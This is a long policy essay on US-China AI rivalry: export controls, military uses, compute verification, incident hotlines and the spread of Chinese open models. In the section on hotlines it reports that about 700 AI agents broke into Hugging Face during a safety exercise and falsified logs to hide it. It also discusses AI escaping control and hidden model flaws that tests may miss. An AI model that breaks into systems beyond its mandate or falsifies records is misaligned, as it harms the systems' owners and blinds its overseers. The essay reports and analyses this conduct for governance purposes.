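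The history of electricity supports Ding's argument. Russia's military was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904. But Ding and Dafoe found that the military couldn't take full advantage of electricity, because Russia had so little electrical industry. It took Russia until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. Ding also argues that China is well behind the United States at sharing technology, facilities and people between its armed forces and civilian industry.

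Graylin's report that American forces used a 20-month-old version of Claude against Iran also suggests that armies adopt AI slowly. But it means an old model can be useful in war. China already has models better than that one, so delaying the PLA's models by a few months won't keep it from using AI.

Denial therefore affects some kinds of military AI much more than others:

- Recognising faces and vehicles, translating, and summarising documents can all run on modest chips. Denial hardly affects them.
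- Open-weight models may be good enough for planning, analysing intelligence and coordinating drones. The PLA can already get these models, so denial can only limit how many copies it runs.
- Frontier models probably have a real advantage in finding new flaws in well-defended software and in speeding up weapons research. Denial can delay these uses by roughly as long as it delays Chinese models in general.

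The number of copies of a model that a military can run matters even when both sides' models are equally good. A military with more chips can search more networks, read more intercepted messages and test more plans at once. Kahl says that American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10 per cent. If each country's military used the same share of its national supply, America's could run about seven times as many copies of a given model.

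But an army can get compute before civilian users do. If the PLA took 5 per cent of Chinese compute and the American armed forces took 1 per cent of American compute, the American forces would have only 1.4 times as much as the PLA. Until military demand becomes very large, most of a chip shortage will fall on Chinese companies and their customers. Denying China chips can slow the PLA's most advanced work in hacking and research, and could limit its use of AI on a massive scale, but it can't keep useful AI out of the PLA.

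### What denial costs

China's most powerful means of retaliation is its control of minerals. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and many other products. In December 2024, the day after Washington extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The US Geological Survey had estimated that losing all Chinese gallium and germanium would cost the American economy about $3.4 billion.

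The dispute escalated in the autumn of 2025, when Washington extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies and Beijing soon announced sweeping new controls on rare earths. The two governments then agreed to suspend both measures for a year. They were also fighting over tariffs, so chip controls weren't the only cause. But retaliation helped get an American control suspended, so it can limit how much technology Washington is able to deny China.

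The strain on allies is harder to quantify. The Cairo Review says that the 2022 controls dragged Japan and the Netherlands into the contest, and that both still object to some of the rules. One early figure for South-east Asia is the $7.8 billion of troubled data-centre loans.

American and allied chip companies, especially Nvidia, have also lost sales. CSIS adds that with less business in China, they reportedly find it harder to follow what Chinese chipmakers are doing. That makes it harder for Washington to tell when a control has stopped working.

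The US government spends little on enforcement by comparison, perhaps too little. The Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls had a budget of about $191 million in 2024. According to CSIS, three men accused of fraud in Singapore bought $390 million worth of servers containing banned Nvidia chips that year. Exporters and data centres also have to pay to check their customers, but there is no good estimate of the total.

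Another drawback of the controls is that they push China to put money and effort into replacements. Chen says Chinese suppliers had less than 10 per cent of their home market for AI chips before the 2022 controls and nearly 50 per cent three years later. CSIS cites press reports that China's share of the world market for memory chips rose from almost nothing to 5 per cent in five years. The controls didn't cause all of this, and Huawei still makes few AI chips compared with Nvidia. This drawback is small if the next three years decide the competition, but it could be the largest of all if the competition lasts thirty years.

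### Six more months

Washington has to keep the controls in place, and keep paying for them, for as long as it wants the six-month delay that leaves China thirteen months behind. Huang has valued the Chinese market at $50 billion. If that is an annual figure, three years of controls would cost Nvidia at most about $150 billion in sales. The actual loss is much smaller as long as Nvidia can sell its chips to other buyers.

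Assuming there is a threshold, extending America's lead from seven months to thirteen matters most if America needs between seven and thirteen months to make its advantage permanent. If it needs only three months, its current lead is enough, and if it needs three years, thirteen months is too short. Someone who dreads Chinese superiority and sees even a 5 per cent chance that the time needed is in that middle range might pay $150 billion for the extension. The longer lead would also let American companies pause for six months to work on safety and still keep today's lead. But if Beijing also came to believe in the threshold, a longer American lead would give it more reason to try something desperate.

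Delaying China by six months is a bad bargain for America, however, if AI spreads slowly. If AI raised China's output by 10 per cent evenly over 20 years, or half a per cent a year, a six-month delay would leave output about a quarter of 1 per cent lower in any given year than it would otherwise have been. Even that assumes that Chinese companies are waiting for better models. If they instead lack engineers who know how to use AI, they would lose almost nothing. America would meanwhile face 20 years of lost sales and possible retaliation, and would probably end up with a strong Chinese chip industry anyway.

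For hacking, the value of a lead depends on how fast companies fix security flaws. Suppose a new American model finds 1,000 serious flaws, and companies can fix 100 a month. If China gets a similar model seven months later, 300 flaws remain. If it takes thirteen months, none remain, but the last three months of the lead add nothing because companies finish the repairs after ten.

If companies fix only 20 flaws a month, 860 are left after seven months and 740 after thirteen. Doubling the rate to 40 a month would leave 720 after seven months, a better result than the delay achieves. Strained relations with allies would do the most harm here, because hackers can get into American companies through foreign suppliers, and those suppliers need the new models to fix their own flaws.

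### What America has done with the time

The Firefox repairs are the clearest case of someone using a lead for defence. But the developers fixed all the bugs within a month, so a two-month lead over China would have been enough. This is better evidence for giving defenders early access than for denying China chips.

Washington also wasted some of its lead in hacking when it cut allies off from Mythos in June 2026.

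The record on safety is also mixed. Anthropic held Mythos back from the public while defenders used it. A lead is supposed to allow that kind of caution, but there is no proof that Anthropic would have rushed the release if China had been closer. The federal government became less cautious in 2025, when America was ahead and the chip controls had been in force for more than two years. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, recount that President Trump rescinded Biden's order requiring AI companies to make basic safety reports, and six months later published a plan called "Winning the Race" that called for removing barriers to innovation.

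Ding credits the administration's plan with recognising that the slow spread of AI through the economy is a problem, but thinks the administration has hurt America's ability to solve it far more than it has helped. CSIS warned in 2025 that the controls were at best a "short-term palliative" unless America and its allies also spent much more on chip research and on training engineers.

If scaling01's forecast is right, Chinese models will match Mythos around March 2027. It would then be much easier for China to exploit any security flaws that Mythos can find and nobody has fixed.

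## Whether the United States and China can agree on limits

If Chinese models match Mythos in the spring of 2027, the United States will want to know how Chinese companies test them before release and whether the Chinese government would give a warning if one got out of control. Export controls can't provide that information, so the United States would need some kind of agreement with China. How hard it would be to reach one depends on what it requires. The options Rostoum lists range from crisis hotlines to red lines on catastrophic capabilities, and a government can accept a hotline without trusting the other side much.

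### From hotlines to limits on training

The least demanding rule would require each government to tell the other about serious AI incidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. If American agents did that to a Chinese hospital, Beijing might have only hours to decide whether it was under attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an incident was not an attack.

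A hotline needs little checking, because both sides gain from avoiding a war that neither wants. But a government caught hacking could still blame a runaway AI agent. Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a list of which ones to share. Chan expects the list to cover accidents that do serious physical or economic harm.

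Shared testing standards would require more cooperation. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (2025), Wharton professor Kevin Werbach notes that both countries already have bodies that assess AI systems and could agree to accept each other's assessments. This would be easier for Washington because Chinese companies often publish their models. American testers can download a DeepSeek model and try it themselves, but Chinese testers can't do this with a closed American model. A rule about releases also wouldn't cover companies' earlier internal use of their models, such as the six weeks Anthropic spent using Mythos.

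Red lines, which are promises never to build or do certain things, are easiest to agree on when they are meant to restrain groups other than the two governments. Treasury Secretary Bessent has suggested that the governments discuss how to keep cyber and biological weapons away from non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons. Limits on the governments' own actions are much harder to agree on. Werbach points out that armies and intelligence agencies value AI for finding unknown software flaws, recruiting spies and disrupting an enemy's AI, and he doubts that either country will give up these uses.

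A cap on training would require the most of both countries. Each would give up abilities whose value it can't know in advance, and if one cheated, it might gain a lead that the other could never close. Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Prevention by consent

Some people nonetheless think prevention could work only through an agreed cap. They argue, under the slogan "contain and verify", that building a powerful system first does not stop the other side from building one later.

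If a Chinese AI had a one-in-fifty chance of disrupting America's control of its nuclear weapons, Washington would find that intolerable, even if its own AI had a nine-in-ten chance of doing the same to China. Beijing would see an American system the same way, so each country needs the other never to build one. Each would also need continuing proof that the other had stopped, because a country that carried on in secret might eventually overtake the one that kept its word, or might lose control of its AI in the rush to catch up.

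Chip controls don't provide that proof, because they tell Washington little about what Chinese laboratories are doing with the chips they have.

The difficulty is getting Beijing to agree. Even under the argument for "contain and verify", this might require a dominant American lead, which the United States may never get. With such a lead, it would also have less reason to let Chinese inspectors into its own laboratories. Other countries would eventually have to join too, since a cap that binds two governments is no use if a third can build the same system. "Contain and verify" is therefore more convincing as an account of what prevention would require than as a plan for achieving it.

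### Prevention by threat

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of prevention that doesn't need a treaty. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

If one country tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then attack power supplies or, at worst, fire missiles at data centres. Since every government would know its project was vulnerable, none would try. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this is roughly the situation already, because data centres are much easier to attack than to defend. To make it more stable, they want governments to spell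 out how they would respond to each kind of provocation, and to build large data centres far from cities.

Critics doubt that a government would notice the bid in time. A missile launch is visible from space, but a laboratory could make a breakthrough with a better algorithm in a data centre that looks the same as it did the day before. Defenders reply that any project big enough to matter would need enormous data centres and thousands of staff, and spies can watch both. This reply is convincing about the buildings but less so about the software. If the spies are late, the laboratory may already have copied the finished model elsewhere, and bombing the data centre won't destroy the copy.

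It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. The proposal is mainly concerned with AI that improves itself with little human involvement, but laboratories are handing over research to AI gradually. Defenders say that nuclear powers have left their own thresholds vague for decades, and that governments can clarify the thresholds by talking. But a laboratory might cross this threshold without realising it, whereas a nuclear power knows whether it has invaded another country.

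The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons is an act of war, so the threat may not be believable, and carrying it out could be worse than the danger it is meant to prevent. Defenders answer that sabotage can start with covert attacks that the victim can endure without retaliating. Threats of such attacks are more believable, but a spoiled training run sets a laboratory back weeks or months, and the laboratory can secure the next run better.

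The same logic gives China a reason to sabotage American laboratories. Anthropic recommends a 24-month American lead, and if Beijing thought that lead was about to become permanent, it would be the provocation that the theory describes.

### What each side could check

A treaty would need reliable ways to see what the other country's data centres are doing, and so would deterrence by sabotage. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, describes 20 ways to monitor or limit the use of AI hardware and rates how close each is to working. His five monitoring methods are the most relevant here:

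| Method | What it could show | Readiness | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Usable now | Use privately owned chips or several providers |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a cluster is training AI | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Disguise the work or split it up |
| Customer checks | Who is behind a rental | Near-term | Split the rental between providers or countries |
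| Power and heat monitoring | That a large, busy data centre exists | Usable now for rough detection | Claim that it is doing other heavy computing |
| Meters on chips | How many calculations each chip has done | Needs research; no working prototype | Tamper with the chip or use one without a meter |

Large data centres are the easiest to find because they use so much electricity and give off heat that infrared cameras can detect from a distance. Ansari cites BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, which used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips would draw about 140 megawatts, more than 900 times as much. Monitors would therefore be very unlikely to miss a frontier project but could easily overlook a small one, and better algorithms keep reducing how large a project must be to reach a given capability.

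Governments could also check where chips are, as the Asia Society wants. A chip with a secret key built in can answer a signal from a trusted server, and the response time limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. This can show that a chip sold to Abu Dhabi isn't in Shanghai. The response time doesn't reveal what the chip is doing, and Huawei would have to agree to build the same feature into its own chips.

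Governments can easily require companies to declare their training runs, but the declarations are hard to confirm. The European Union puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI also used a threshold, but Ansari notes that both relied on figures the companies reported themselves. An inspector who knew how many chips a site had could at least work out the maximum number of calculations it could have done. Ten thousand H100s take about a month to do 10²⁵ calculations at typical efficiency. If the owner of such a site declared no large training run all year, the inspector could not tell from the chip count whether the chips had been used to answer customers' questions or for a hidden training run ten times the threshold.

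Software that recognises training could help inspectors tell training runs from other jobs. It has been right 95 per cent of the time when operators cooperated. But if only ten in every thousand jobs are training runs, and the software wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, inspectors will get about 50 false alarms for every nine or ten real ones. Nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who try to fool it.

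Meters built into the chips would be much better evidence. One design would use only about half a per cent of an H100's transistors. The H100 already counts its calculations, but its designers meant the counters for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, which means between late 2031 and 2034, counting from his paper's publication. The AI Futures Project expects China to have plenty of its own chips at about that time, unless America enforces its controls strictly. The meters might therefore become common just as Chinese developers stop needing the chips that have them.

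Ansari thinks it is enough for inspectors to be able to tell that someone has interfered with a meter, even if they can't prevent it. International nuclear inspectors use seals this way. This approach suits a cap on training, because a frontier training run takes weeks or months and the other side would have time to respond, but it doesn't suit a rule about military software, which an army can change in minutes.

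### What the two governments have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), they compared views on risks and agreed that AI brought both dangers and opportunities. China also protested against American restrictions on its AI. Tarun Chhabra, one of the American chairs, later defended Anthropic's policy on China before the Senate.

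That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments announced this only in their accounts of the meeting, although Werbach calls it a signed agreement. It was an easy promise to make, since neither leader is likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war.

The two countries agreed to new talks on AI safety when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Former officials quoted in Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) argue that such talks are useful to Washington whatever they produce, because American officials learn about China's progress and weaknesses. (Beijing can presumably see this too.)

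Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, in September, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held a "first dialogue" on AI during their latest round of trade talks. Xi then visited Washington. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange by November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the same two results but calls the technology "artificial intelligence", a term the White House said the leaders had agreed to drop.

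The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. The Chinese account says that AI should remain under human control but does not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

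Even Bessent's version leaves unclear how much an officer must approve. The rule could require an officer to confirm every strike, or it could let an officer approve a whole operation in the morning and let AI choose each target for the rest of the day. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

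It isn't clear whether the promised November dialogue took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, while Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin, still described it as due on the 24th. Neither government seems to have announced afterwards that it had taken place. The White House may have regarded the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange it had promised.

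The agenda was modest. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, said in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the talks could define what counts as a serious risk and settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what should happen if it doesn't. Agreeing on those details would turn the announced incident channel into something like an obligation to report. In November it was still unclear what the channel would cover and how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

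The United States and China have a dialogue, a plan for a hotline and some statements of principle, but they have published no binding limit on what either may build and no way to verify compliance with one.

### Whether controls help or hurt

Supporters of denying China advanced AI expect a large American lead to persuade Beijing to negotiate. Two experts on AI and China partly support this view. Chan thinks Trump's confidence that America is ahead gives him "more leeway" to approve talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder to negotiate.

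But Trump has also used America's lead as a reason to share less. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said after the September summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added that America would not be "putting on brakes". Because he feels this secure, Trump may be happy to set up a hotline but see no reason to accept a cap.

Controls are also useful in a negotiation only if Washington is willing to trade them, as it did in the 2025 truce over rare earths. There is no public sign that it has offered to relax a control in return for a limit on AI. When it allowed H200 sales, it asked for a tariff instead. Bessent has also kept competition separate from limits on AI, saying that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions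 should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The evidence that export controls destroy the trust needed for talks is mixed. Beijing complained about them in Geneva, and on 17 November it threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead with the new rule on renting chips. Yet that same week Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power, and the Chinese account of their meeting left out the chip dispute. Sky News Arabia reports that Washington later warned companies that they could lose assets in China under new Chinese regulations if they obeyed American export controls. Beijing in turn accused Washington of double standards and told it to drop its unilateral restrictions.

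So far the controls haven't prevented agreements that require little of either country, but they could do much more damage to one that needs inspections. An accurate list of China's AI chips would include the smuggled ones, and inspectors who visited its data centres would learn which companies were using them. Beijing could reasonably fear that the Commerce Department would use this information to cut off the supply. Washington could promise not to punish anyone for chips on the list, but that would mean accepting some of the smuggling it is trying to stop.

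Export controls differ in how they affect verification. Restrictions on chipmaking machines keep chip production in a few allied countries for longer, which leaves more time to put meters in the world's chips. Bans on selling chips push Chinese developers towards Huawei, whose chips the United States can't fit with meters. Someone who cared mainly about a future treaty might therefore block the machines and sell China some metered chips. Beijing might refuse the metered chips, however. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20 chip.

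The size of the American lead would affect the terms of any limit. If both countries could train models up to the level of the best American one today, China would reach the limit in about seven months and America's lead would be gone. If each had to stop where it was, China would be agreeing to stay behind. The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviets had roughly caught up and neither side had to accept obvious inferiority. If efforts to hold China back widen the gap, China will have more reason to want a limit, but the two countries will find it harder to agree on where to set it.

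## Whose AI and whose rules other countries adopt

The United States can compete for influence over other countries without Beijing's consent. Many people in Washington treat the contests over AI models and AI rules as the same thing. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) warns that American companies could lose the race for users around the world and, with it, the ability to set technical standards and norms for AI. This warning assumes that other countries are taking up Chinese AI, for which there is a fair amount of evidence, and that they will then follow Chinese rules, for which there is very little.

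### The competing offers

The American AI Exports Program offers foreign buyers complete AI systems. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, a package must include chips and servers, data systems, models, security, and applications for a field such as education or health care. A package normally meets the American-content requirement if at least 51 per cent of its hardware, by value, comes from the United States. American officials help market the packages abroad, and the companies offering them get quicker decisions on export licences and help seeking federal finance.

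The programme started slowly. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described delays and some confusion in March. Groups of companies then submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department chose 33 of these groups on 16 November, and that from 30 November companies could also seek support for a single deal without offering a whole system. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.) Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the 33 groups. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* notes that they have won government help but not contracts.

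The official purpose, according to the International Trade Administration, is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, worry that the government will approve deals that companies would have made anyway. The largest recent deal doesn't settle whether they are right. In November, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that Qatar could buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of American chips (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Qatar can afford the best chips, and it probably needed permission to buy them more than it needed persuading.

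China gives its models away or sells access to them cheaply. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although Artificial Analysis gave them the same score. Luong says such prices are low partly because Chinese customers don't like paying for software, and adds that Beijing subsidises access to models. China also sells hardware. Huawei has been expanding aggressively in Europe and Latin America, according to the Hindustan Times article *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI*.

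China's diplomatic offer includes its Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025, a policy statement that promotes open-source work across borders, shared AI resources and lower barriers to using AI. China also proposed a body that countries can join, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos are among the Asian members. The United Nations secretary-general attended the ceremony. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives aims such as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", which are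 too general to oblige anyone to do much.

The European Union's offer is a law, the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024, though its duties take effect in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, regulates risky ones and puts extra duties on the makers of the most powerful models. It binds the EU's 27 members and any foreign company that sells AI there.

The United Nations process on AI is open to all 193 member states but is not binding. In 2025 the General Assembly agreed to create a panel of 40 scientists to report on AI and a regular dialogue between governments on how to govern it.

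A country can accept several of these offers at once. Brazil, for example, can belong to the Shanghai organisation, take part in the UN dialogue, buy American chips and write a law similar to Europe's.

### How widely people use Chinese models

OpenRouter is an American service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. In August 2026, 60 per cent of the tokens from its American users went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese (Uren, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, 2026). In October, the three most popular models on the service were all Chinese (Reuters, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026).

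OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, because they have made an effort to shop around. The figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they could easily exaggerate the Chinese share. But they also leave out companies that download a Chinese model and run it on their own machines. That is one reason the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated American use of Chinese models jointly with the House committee on China, found that the models were already widely used but hard to track.

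A model's share of tokens can also be very different from its share of revenue. Uren notes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. If 60 per cent of tokens went to models at a thirtieth of the price of the rest, those models would earn only about 5 per cent of the revenue. At a quarter of the price, which is roughly how Kimi K2.5 compares with GPT-5.2, they would earn 27 per cent. Token counts are better for judging which models developers build on, but revenue is a better guide to who can afford to build the next model.

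Alibaba's Qwen was the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and had more than 100,000 derivatives, or modified versions, there by March 2026. A derivative could be a hospital's diagnostic tool or a student's experiment, and the total doesn't show which countries the developers live in.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for signs of the models' use in software projects, scientific papers and patents. American and Chinese developers adopted the main open models at similar rates just after release, but adoption levelled off sooner in America. Researchers in both countries referred to Chinese open models about equally often. American patents often mentioned ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's Llama but hardly ever mentioned Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect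 that companies use the Chinese models but prefer not to admit it in a legal document. Another possible reason is that patent applications usually become public only 18 months after filing, so many of them date from before the Chinese models were popular.

Some companies have confirmed that they use Chinese models. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, though it says its AI runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models". DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models. An American government website also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

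All this shows that Chinese models are popular with developers in the United States, where American companies ought to be strongest. It shows much less about Africa, Latin America or South-east Asia, where the two governments are competing for customers. Comparable figures for those regions would be more useful than more download counts.

### From using a model to following its maker's rules

An AI model could spread its maker's politics to the countries that use it. Chinese law requires public AI services to respect "core socialist values", and the American testing centre CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese government narratives more often than American models did. A student in Nairobi who asks such a model about Taiwan may get the Chinese government's answer. Such answers matter for what people believe, but influencing beliefs is far from getting Kenya's parliament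 to adopt Chinese AI law, and no study seems to have traced a connection between the two.

China could more plausibly gain influence through technical standards. Wong and Fedasiuk argue that cheap Chinese models could entrench Chinese standards abroad, and Chinese policy documents link open models to standards and compatible interfaces. Luong credits DeepSeek with helping to popularise reasoning models and a design that uses only part of a large model for each token, both of which are now normal in leading models everywhere. But these are engineering methods, and American companies could adopt them without accepting any Chinese view about surveillance or censorship. Standards could do more for China commercially, for example if popular software worked best on Huawei's chips.

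Dependence on a supplier has the clearest effect on what governments do. Malaysia, for example, began requiring export permits for AI chips after the United States threatened to restrict shipments. Washington is now making such threats more openly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the official text of the November rule on renting chips, warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements. So a country that relies on American chips may well change its rules to keep getting them. But the rules Washington has obtained this way concern the chips themselves and have little to do with how Malaysia treats facial recognition or tests a medical AI.

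Governments also copy laws they like, whoever supplies their technology. Brazil's 2018 data protection law borrows heavily from the European Union's, although Brazilians mostly use American software. Europe had few internet giants of its own, but it had a large market and a finished law that other legislatures could adapt. If AI follows the same pattern, the EU's AI Act could have more influence than American or Chinese models.

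Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers had made extensive use of American open models. China didn't adopt American AI policy as a result. American companies now use Chinese models, and the main political response has been a campaign in Congress to restrict those models.

### Why open weights give their makers less control

If OpenAI or Alibaba runs a model on its own servers, it can change the model's answers, raise the price or refuse a customer, but it can't do any of that to a copy on somebody else's machine. Thomson Reuters, the Canadian company that owns the Reuters news agency, uses a version of Alibaba's Qwen that it has "substantially retrained" and runs entirely on its own systems. In 2025 Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China.

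This kind of modification is common and often improves the model. Jin and colleagues compared official releases with versions that other developers had adapted, and the best adaptations repeatedly matched or beat the originals in every size class. The advantage shrank as models got bigger.

Big models are also expensive to run. At one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters alone would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips. A poor country's health ministry is unlikely to retrain a model that large and will probably rent access from a cloud company and accept the default settings. This gives the cloud company some of the control that the developer has lost.

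Retraining may also fail to remove a hidden flaw. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that ordinary tests could miss differences in how Chinese models behave. Uren finds this part of the committee's argument vague, because any AI system may have flaws that are hard to detect. He notes that DoorDash already treats its models' outputs as untrustworthy and adds other safeguards.

The committee also sees open release as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and says the strategy's money-making stage has begun. Chinese companies could attract users with free models and then charge for the newest ones. But a customer who refused to pay would still have the old model and could switch to another supplier. Switching is easy enough that OpenRouter has built a business on it. A cut-off would do the most harm to governments that had bought Chinese chips, cloud services and support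 as well as the model.

### Depending on neither side

Many governments would rather not choose between the United States and China. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States let the world use GPS but kept the ability to deny access in a crisis. That possibility was enough to make Europe, Russia and China build or revive their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe did so despite having been allied with the United States for decades.

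Few countries can do the same with frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and say that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the relevant computing power. They think smaller countries should concentrate on controlling where models run, how people use them and what happens to the data, and should pool resources with their neighbours. They also warn against relying too much on China's generosity, because Beijing could stop its companies from releasing future models, for instance if somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

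A sensible middle power might therefore run a Chinese model on American chips in its own data centre, under a law based on Europe's. American officials would see this as a partial defeat and Chinese officials as a partial victory, but neither government would have much influence over how that country governed AI.

### What denial does to the contest

A shortage of chips makes it harder for Chinese companies to run their models for foreign customers. Moonshot and Zhipu have both struggled to serve their existing customers. The shortage helps American cloud companies. It also affects China's influence, because a government that rents AI from China is more exposed to Chinese pressure than one that has downloaded a Chinese model.

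But the shortage also gives Chinese companies a reason to release their models openly, since customers who run a model themselves don't need the developer's chips. Jin and colleagues found some evidence that American controls encouraged this. They counted "forks", the copies of software projects that developers make to work on. Around major American policy announcements, forks of Chinese-linked language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American-linked ones. The increase was largest around controls on computing power.

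The increase amounts to one extra copy of a Chinese-linked project every seven weeks. The comparison with American projects rules out some explanations, such as a worldwide surge of interest in AI, but something else that happened in China at the same time could have caused the increase. The Chinese government had encouraged open innovation since 2015, and both countries had policies favouring open-source AI before the chip controls. Luong leaves open whether China chose openness or was forced into it. The controls probably strengthened an existing preference for openness.

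If so, trying to deny China advanced AI has pushed it towards the kind of export that spreads fastest and gives it the least control. American companies that sell models should worry about this more than American officials who fear that other countries will adopt Chinese rules.

Denial hurts the United States more when it makes American suppliers look unreliable. After Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models in June 2026, the French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. The November rule on renting chips came out in the same week as the list of 33 export groups, so the Commerce Department was offering American AI to the world while making it harder for five countries to get the chips. Two of them, Indonesia and Brazil, had joined China's new organisation four months earlier. Washington cited the risk of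 diversion, and nothing suggests it was punishing them for joining.

The rule exempts American companies, so Microsoft could fill a data centre in Jakarta without a licence, while an Indonesian company would need one. The exemption protects against smuggling and wins business for American cloud companies, but it leaves Indonesia more dependent on them. Friendly countries have complaints too. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers of advanced chips can't qualify for one of the rule's two approved categories, so those without the other approval face immediate disruption.

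None of the five countries has much choice in the short run, because Huawei can't supply enough chips even for China. American unreliability may do the United States little harm until there is a good alternative, but a lot of harm after that, since the GPS case suggests that governments remember being let down.

### The proposed ban on Chinese open models

Officials have also considered keeping Chinese models out of the United States. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* cites an Axios report that the Commerce Department drafted rules as early as summer 2025 and that advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them. Officials returned to the idea after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The options included sanctions on Chinese laboratories, official security warnings, and making American companies that host Chinese models liable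 for security problems.

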